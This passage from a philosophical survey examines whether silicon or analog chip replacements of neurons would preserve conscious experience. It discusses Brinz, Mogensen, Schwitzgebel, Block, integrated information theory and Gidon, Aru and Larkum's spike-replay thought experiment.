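3. They change through the processes the model specifies.

Brinz illustrates this with a model of a forest fire on a grid, in which a burning tree sets its neighbours alight and then leaves an empty square. A laptop can simulate the fire with charged and uncharged capacitors, but nothing burns. Students could put candles on a chessboard and light or remove them according to the rules. The candles burn, but the students spread the fire, so this meets the second condition and not the third. If they instead set out matches close enough to ignite one another, heat spreads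 the fire, and the board duplicates the forest fire relative to that model.

From a detailed model of a mammal's brain, Brinz then derives six requirements for duplicating it. The parts must have electrical properties like those of neurons and synapses, produce spikes, and work by moving ions. The synapses must depend on dopamine and enzymes and change over both short and long periods, and everything must have the right connections. Separate devices already meet most of these requirements. For example, the silicon neuron spikes, and Keene and colleagues' synapse responds to dopamine. But Brinz says that no existing brain-like computer comes close to meeting them all.

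Duplicating a computation is easier because a computation doesn't require a particular material. A logic gate, for example, can use voltages or magnetism. Brinz therefore doesn't require specific properties and processes when the model describes a computation. He still requires that some measurable property rise and fall in proportion to each variable, and that the parts affect one another in the arrangement the model describes.

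The units of a standard artificial neural network take weighted sums of their inputs, like those in Siegelmann's networks. Memristors can compute such a sum, with voltages as the inputs and conductances as the weights. The current through each memristor is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add where the wires meet. With inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts and conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, the total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamps. Doubling a weight means doubling a physical conductance. A digital computer typically stores each weight as a pattern of 32 charged or uncharged capacitors, and doubling the weight doesn't double the charge. The capacitors for two connected units also have no more contact with each other than those for two unconnected units. Brinz concludes that analog memristor chips are candidates for duplicating neural structures relative to simple models like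 this one, and that ordinary digital computers only simulate those structures.

He uses "analog" to mean continuous, and says the hardware must be continuous because the weights in most of these models can take any value. But he allows a margin of error, since no physical system matches a model exactly. A chip that changed its conductance in small equal steps would seem to qualify if the steps fell within that margin. The digital computer's code is what counts against it, as in Arvan and Maley's argument.

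One might object that the number the computer's capacitors represent is a property that rises and falls with the weight. That number belongs to the capacitors as a group, but temperature is also a property of a whole collection of molecules, and scientists can measure it. Brinz answers that hotter and colder don't depend on anyone's choice of scale, whereas the same charges would represent a different number under a different coding standard. This answer is good for a computer on a desk but less convincing for a chip in living tissue. Some patterns of charge cause the chip to inject more current than others, and the size of that current orders the patterns independently of any convention.

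Whether something is a duplicate always depends on the model. Brinz compares a mechanical heart, which pumps blood, with a heart printed from human tissue, which has the right cells but can't pump. Each duplicates a real heart relative to a different model. A memristor chip may likewise duplicate a neuron relative to a weighted sum, but that model leaves out spikes, dendrites and nitric oxide, so the chip could still be useless among living cells. Prinz and Marder's digital neuron was only a simulation internally, yet lobster neurons responded to it because it delivered real current to them.

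Testing Chirimuuta's claim that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be something like a duplicate therefore requires choosing a model of the neuron first. That choice matters even more in arguments about consciousness. Someone who thinks experience depends on moving ions will include them in the model and count every silicon chip as a simulation, while someone who thinks it depends on a pattern of computation will leave them out and may count some of the same chips as duplicates. Brinz's definitions make this disagreement easier to state, but they can't settle which properties of a neuron matter to experience.

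## Whether the same function guarantees the same experience

Suppose engineers overcame every obstacle described so far and built a chip that affected other cells exactly as a neuron does. A brain made of such chips would control its body as before. Several of Chalmers's critics accept for the sake of argument that such a chip could be built, but deny that the brain would necessarily have the same experiences as the original.

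### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Chalmers argues that if the all-silicon Robot had no experience, then experience must have either stopped abruptly or faded. If it faded, half-replaced patients like Joe would have been badly wrong about what they felt. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) describes a third way for experience to end and rejects the premise that if absent qualia are possible, fading qualia are possible too.

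On Mogensen's account, the patient starts out with vivid experience. After enough operations, there is no fact of the matter about whether he still has it, and after more operations he definitely doesn't. He never has a dimmer experience in between. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which admirers gradually replace tiny pieces with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

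Mogensen supposes that experience is a certain pattern of activity across a living brain, as water is liquid H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity, because "brain" has no exact boundary. Suppose we could reasonably require anywhere from 30 to 70 percent living neurons for something to count as a brain. A patient with 60 percent would then have a brain under three quarters of the reasonable cutoffs, and a patient with 40 percent under one quarter. Some philosophers treat such fractions as degrees of truth. On that view, "This patient is conscious" would gradually become less true, and no single operation would take it from true to false.

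Nobody in this series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what his experience is like. Joe might wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but Mogensen doesn't think this should trouble us. We have learned that conscious people judge their own experience fairly accurately, but we have no agreed cases of borderline consciousness from which to learn whether the same holds there.

If the surgeons replaced all of Joe's visual neurons first, it seems he would hear the basketball crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he saw the game. Mogensen avoids this result by assuming that the activity behind hearing is conscious only as part of an overall pattern that ties the senses together. Joe's overall pattern still includes visual information, now carried by chips, so the whole pattern either counts as brain activity or doesn't. Someone blind from brain damage is different, because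 their overall pattern contains no visual information.

This assumption, which he calls neural holism, is controversial. In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need for it the greatest weakness of the reply. But Chalmers accepts a related holism about experience. Some people reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. Such activity might never become available for report, which would cast doubt on Chalmers's assumption that conscious people judge their experience accurately.

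Borderline consciousness may be harder to accept than holism. Whether Joe's headache hurts doesn't seem to be a question about words, unlike whether a half-gold statue is a bronze. Chalmers shares the intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually, which makes a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures hard to believe. He adds that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that consciousness isn't a form of brain activity. This defence is fair, but his main reply still requires accepting that there may be no fact about whether someone is in pain.

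He also replies to philosophers who think vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, a single operation would end Joe's experience. Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about bright yellow socks repeatedly in pencil, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Joe's experience might similarly represent vivid colours right up to the end. We mostly notice what our experiences represent, so Joe would have no error to notice.

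Others have argued that an abrupt end wouldn't require a break in the laws of nature. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), whom Mogensen discusses, suppose that the vividness of experience, H, follows the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L depends on the number of active neurons. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the stable level of H falls smoothly from 1 to about 0.71. Below −0.25, the only stable level is zero, so vividness collapses. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, gives the more everyday example of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every intermediate value as it collapses. Even so, the equation shows how faint experience could fail to last in any patient even if the laws are smooth, so Joe's predicament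 might last only a moment.

### Why Joe's word may not count

Mogensen tries to avoid attributing a large error to Joe. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, asks why such an error should surprise the people Chalmers wants to persuade. They suspect that Robot has no experience, even though it will say that it sees bright red, so they must already doubt that such statements are reliable when they come from silicon.

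People who doubt Robot's reports should also doubt those of a patient with one remaining neuron, who is almost the same as Robot. But they trust the person at the other end of the series, whose brain is intact. For the cases in between, they have to decide whether to extend their trust towards Robot or their distrust towards that person, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the story that favours trust. So the replacement argument works only on people who already trust the reports in question.

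Chalmers can reply that his rule about accurate judgement covers conscious beings, and that Joe, unlike Robot, is supposed to be conscious. But we have only checked the rule on people with brains made entirely of neurons. Schwitzgebel also explains why the rule might fail for Joe. Suppose a living part of the brain handles introspection by using signals from the visual areas to detect whether they are producing an experience of red. If a silicon visual area sends the usual signal without producing the experience, the living part will wrongly conclude that the experience is occurring. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is unlikely to be this tidy, but the same error would occur in any system that relied on those signals.

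Block makes a similar criticism. Chalmers says that nothing in Joe is malfunctioning, because everything in him works as it did in the original person. Block answers that this defines malfunction purely by functional organization, which is the point in dispute. He argues that if introspection is supposed to detect experience, Joe's introspection has broken down.

Given the audience problem, Chalmers has to argue that it is simpler to suppose everyone in the series is conscious and right than to suppose their reports stop being true partway along. Schwitzgebel accepts this, but notes that the intended audience already suspects that nature isn't simple in this way. He doesn't reject Chalmers's conclusion, and has defended a similar one for a different reason: humans are unlikely to be among the few intelligent species in the universe made of the right material for consciousness.

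### Whether the replies reach dancing qualia

In Chalmers's second argument, a switch makes a person's experience alternate between red and blue. This rules out some of these ways of avoiding the conclusion, because the person is conscious throughout and looking straight at the colour. Chalmers first thought this the stronger argument, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the one about fading.

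Schwitzgebel's reply still applies. He compares the switch to a device that turns the light from a red tree green before it reaches your eyes. Even with excellent eyesight, you will call the tree green. Likewise, if the silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain the signals that normally accompany red, we should expect the person to report red. If the switch changes the part of the brain that introspects, the person may have no memory or concept for comparing the two experiences.

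Mogensen doesn't discuss the red and blue case, but on the biological view he describes, flipping the switch couldn't change the person's experience from red to blue. On this view, a different experience requires a different pattern of brain activity, and the chips keep the pattern the same. Flipping the switch could still make it less clear that the person was conscious. Someone who thinks silicon produces its own kind of experience can't use this reply and would need Schwitzgebel's.

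Aides argues that the person might notice the switching, because random noise could make the neural circuit and its backup drift into slightly different states. Switching between them would be like alternating between the frames of two similar videos, which might flicker even if each video looked normal by itself. However, switching between two living circuits with independent noise would produce the same flicker, so noticing it would not show that silicon changes experience.

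### Integrated information theory

These replies weaken the arguments for Chalmers's principle without showing that it is false. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, implies that a system can do everything a brain does and still lack the brain's experience. The theory assumes that every experience has certain features, and infers what a physical system would need to have experiences with those features. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much cause-and-effect structure the system has as a whole, beyond that of its parts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

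Two small counters illustrate the idea. Each has two units that are on (1) or off (0), and each lights a lamp on every fourth step. The first counter cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its right-hand unit flips at every step whatever the left-hand unit does, so influence runs only from right to left. The second counter cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10. Its left-hand unit copies the right-hand unit's previous state, and its right-hand unit takes the opposite of the left-hand unit's previous state. The lamps flash identically, but the units depend on each other only in the second counter. The theory counts the second pair as a single whole and the first as two separate parts.

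*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) makes this point with three small networks that behave identically and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but have different internal connections. One has a Φ of 21.01 in the theory's units. A second also forms a single whole, but has a simpler causal structure and a lower Φ, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* explains. If the theory is right, the networks don't have the same experience even though they function the same way.

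In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory to a basic computer that simulates another system made of simple on-off units. They found that the two could be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performed. They think the same could be true of a computer that simulated every neuron in a brain.

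Tononi and Koch (2014) argue in *Consciousness* that simulating a brain on a computer doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a star doesn't bend the space around the computer. Under integrated information theory, whether the computer is conscious depends on its physical parts, such as its transistors, and not on what they represent in the program. Each transistor directly affects only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny wholes with very low Φ.

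Chalmers could agree with integrated information theory about the two counters, since the units in each depend on each other in different ways and the counters therefore don't share a fine-grained functional organization. He disagrees with the theory about the computer, because he counts two simulated neurons as interacting if the state of one reliably determines what happens to the other, even if a processor carries out every step in between. Integrated information theory counts only the causal structure of the hardware.

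This makes the design of the replacement very important. *What we are is more than what we do*, a 2021 paper by proponents, says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A good candidate would be a set of analog chips, each replacing one neuron and keeping its connections. Being analog isn't enough, though, and the theory doesn't require it, since its own examples use on-off units. If each chip contained a fast digital processor, we would have to work out whether the chips or the much smaller parts inside them formed the whole with the most Φ. If the surgeons then moved all the chips' programs onto one conventional computer, the patient's behaviour could stay the same while, on this theory, his experience disappeared.

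Proponents therefore have to accept that a patient could lose his experience and go on describing it. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations on the replacement story to challenge them on this. They can borrow Schwitzgebel's reply, or say that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does. Both answers are consistent, but neither gives someone who doesn't already hold the theory a reason to accept its account of consciousness.

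### Block on roles and realizers

Ned Block has long held that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs, according to Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is the physical mechanism that produces the pattern. Being fragile, for example, is a role, because a fragile thing breaks if you hit it. The realizer is whatever in the material makes it break, which may differ between a wine glass and a dry biscuit.

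Block argues that consciousness may require the electrochemical processing in neurons, which signal by moving ions and releasing chemicals. He thinks computational functionalists have overlooked this possibility. They find the computations that seem to go with experience in a conscious brain and conclude that those computations are enough, but in every brain we know of, biological mechanisms carry them out. A chip could perform the same computations by moving electrons through silicon and still not be conscious.

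This leaves open whether electrochemical processing is necessary. The usual evidence can't rule it out, because role and realizer occur together in everyone we study. Block looks for cases that separate the two. Some simple animals share our electrochemical machinery but perform few of the computations that leading theories require, while an advanced computer might perform those computations without the machinery. Evidence that such animals are conscious would therefore count in favour of realizers. But researchers would first need a sign of consciousness in them that didn't already assume one side's answer.

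### Playing a recording back into the brain

Most replacement thought experiments change the material of the neurons but preserve the causal links between them. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) instead keep the neurons and override the links. They imagine recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Researchers then play the recording back into the same neurons, using a technique called voltage clamp. An amplifier holds each cell's voltage at its recorded value, overriding any other input. Experimenters have already done this at a single synapse in a squid, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it did to the original spike.

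The thought experiment has three steps, each with the same question: does she experience green?

1. The researchers replay the spikes, and she presses the button again. If she experiences nothing, spikes aren't enough for consciousness, because every neuron fired as before.
2. They use light to block her synapses during the replay. If she experienced green in step 1 but doesn't now, something at the synapses must matter even though it makes no difference to the firing.
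3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and replay its part of the recording there. Anyone who says that this ends the experience has to explain why a scalpel matters when blocking the synapses didn't. Anyone who says that it ends only when the tissue is moved away has to explain why distance matters.

Someone who answers yes every time must accept that the neurons could be scattered far apart and still jointly produce an experience of green.

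Integrated information theory implies that the experience would not survive step 1, because the clamp stops the neurons from affecting one another. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field allow it to continue until step 3, when moving the tissue changes the field. Gidon and colleagues think several other theories give no reason why it would end at any step. Chalmers does have a reason to deny that it continues, because his definition requires the right responses even in states the brain never enters, and a neuron that follows a recording would fire the same way whatever its neighbours did.

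In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum used this requirement against functionalists. They simulated a network of five neurons in which green light makes all five fire, while red or blue light makes only one fire. They recorded the response to green light, then showed the network green light again with the clamp switched on. The neurons matched the recording on their own, so the clamp injected no current. If the light had been red, the clamp would have forced them to fire as if it were green.

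During the second green light, the clamp did nothing, and the neurons affected one another normally. But because the clamp had removed every alternative response, the neurons no longer performed the original computation. A functionalist who thinks the computation produces experience therefore seems forced to say that an idle device can change or end that experience. Gidon and colleagues point out that integrated information theory has the same odd consequence, though its proponents can accept it more easily because they identify consciousness with what a system could do to itself.

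A functionalist might answer that the neurons keep their ability to respond to other inputs, even though the clamp would prevent those responses. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam would stop it from breaking. If the clamp is like the foam, the brain keeps its functional organization while the clamp is idle, and the experience can continue. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system because it changes how the system would respond to other inputs. The paradox therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary, which Chalmers's definition doesn't specify.

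### What evidence could decide

Chalmers, Block and the proponents of integrated information theory all expect the same behaviour from a patient with equivalent chips so, as Klatzmann and Doerig noted, no test of what people say or do can show which of them is right. A brain scan could show that the causal structure or the chemistry had changed, but not whether the change affected the patient's experience.

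Gidon and colleagues suggest studying visual prostheses, which let some blind people see through electrodes in the visual cortex. If consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, adding more electrodes could eventually make vision worse, because the implant would override those interactions. That would be a striking result, but if vision didn't get worse, the result would be hard to interpret, because a patient whose stimulated area sent its usual signals to the rest of the brain would report seeing well whether or not the experience had faded.

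*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, a 2025 paper sympathetic to integrated information theory, argues that the dispute will be settled by how well each theory explains human consciousness, not by more sophisticated machines. A theory that explained a wide range of facts about human experience would give us some reason to trust what it implied about chips. But when people fall asleep or undergo anaesthesia, their brains change in function, causal structure and chemistry at once, so it is hard to tell which change matters to consciousness. Integrated information theory unusually predicts that a brain could be conscious while all its neurons were silent, provided they could still affect one another. This would be hard to test, because a person in that state couldn't report anything, and silent neurons would probably leave no memory to report later.

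In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might think essential to consciousness. One is that having an experience puts you in a position to know about it, which would make Joe's hidden error impossible. Another is that an experience is always either definitely present or definitely absent, which would defeat Mogensen's main reply. Schwitzgebel argues that we can't determine which of the ten are essential through introspection or by analyzing the concept of consciousness.
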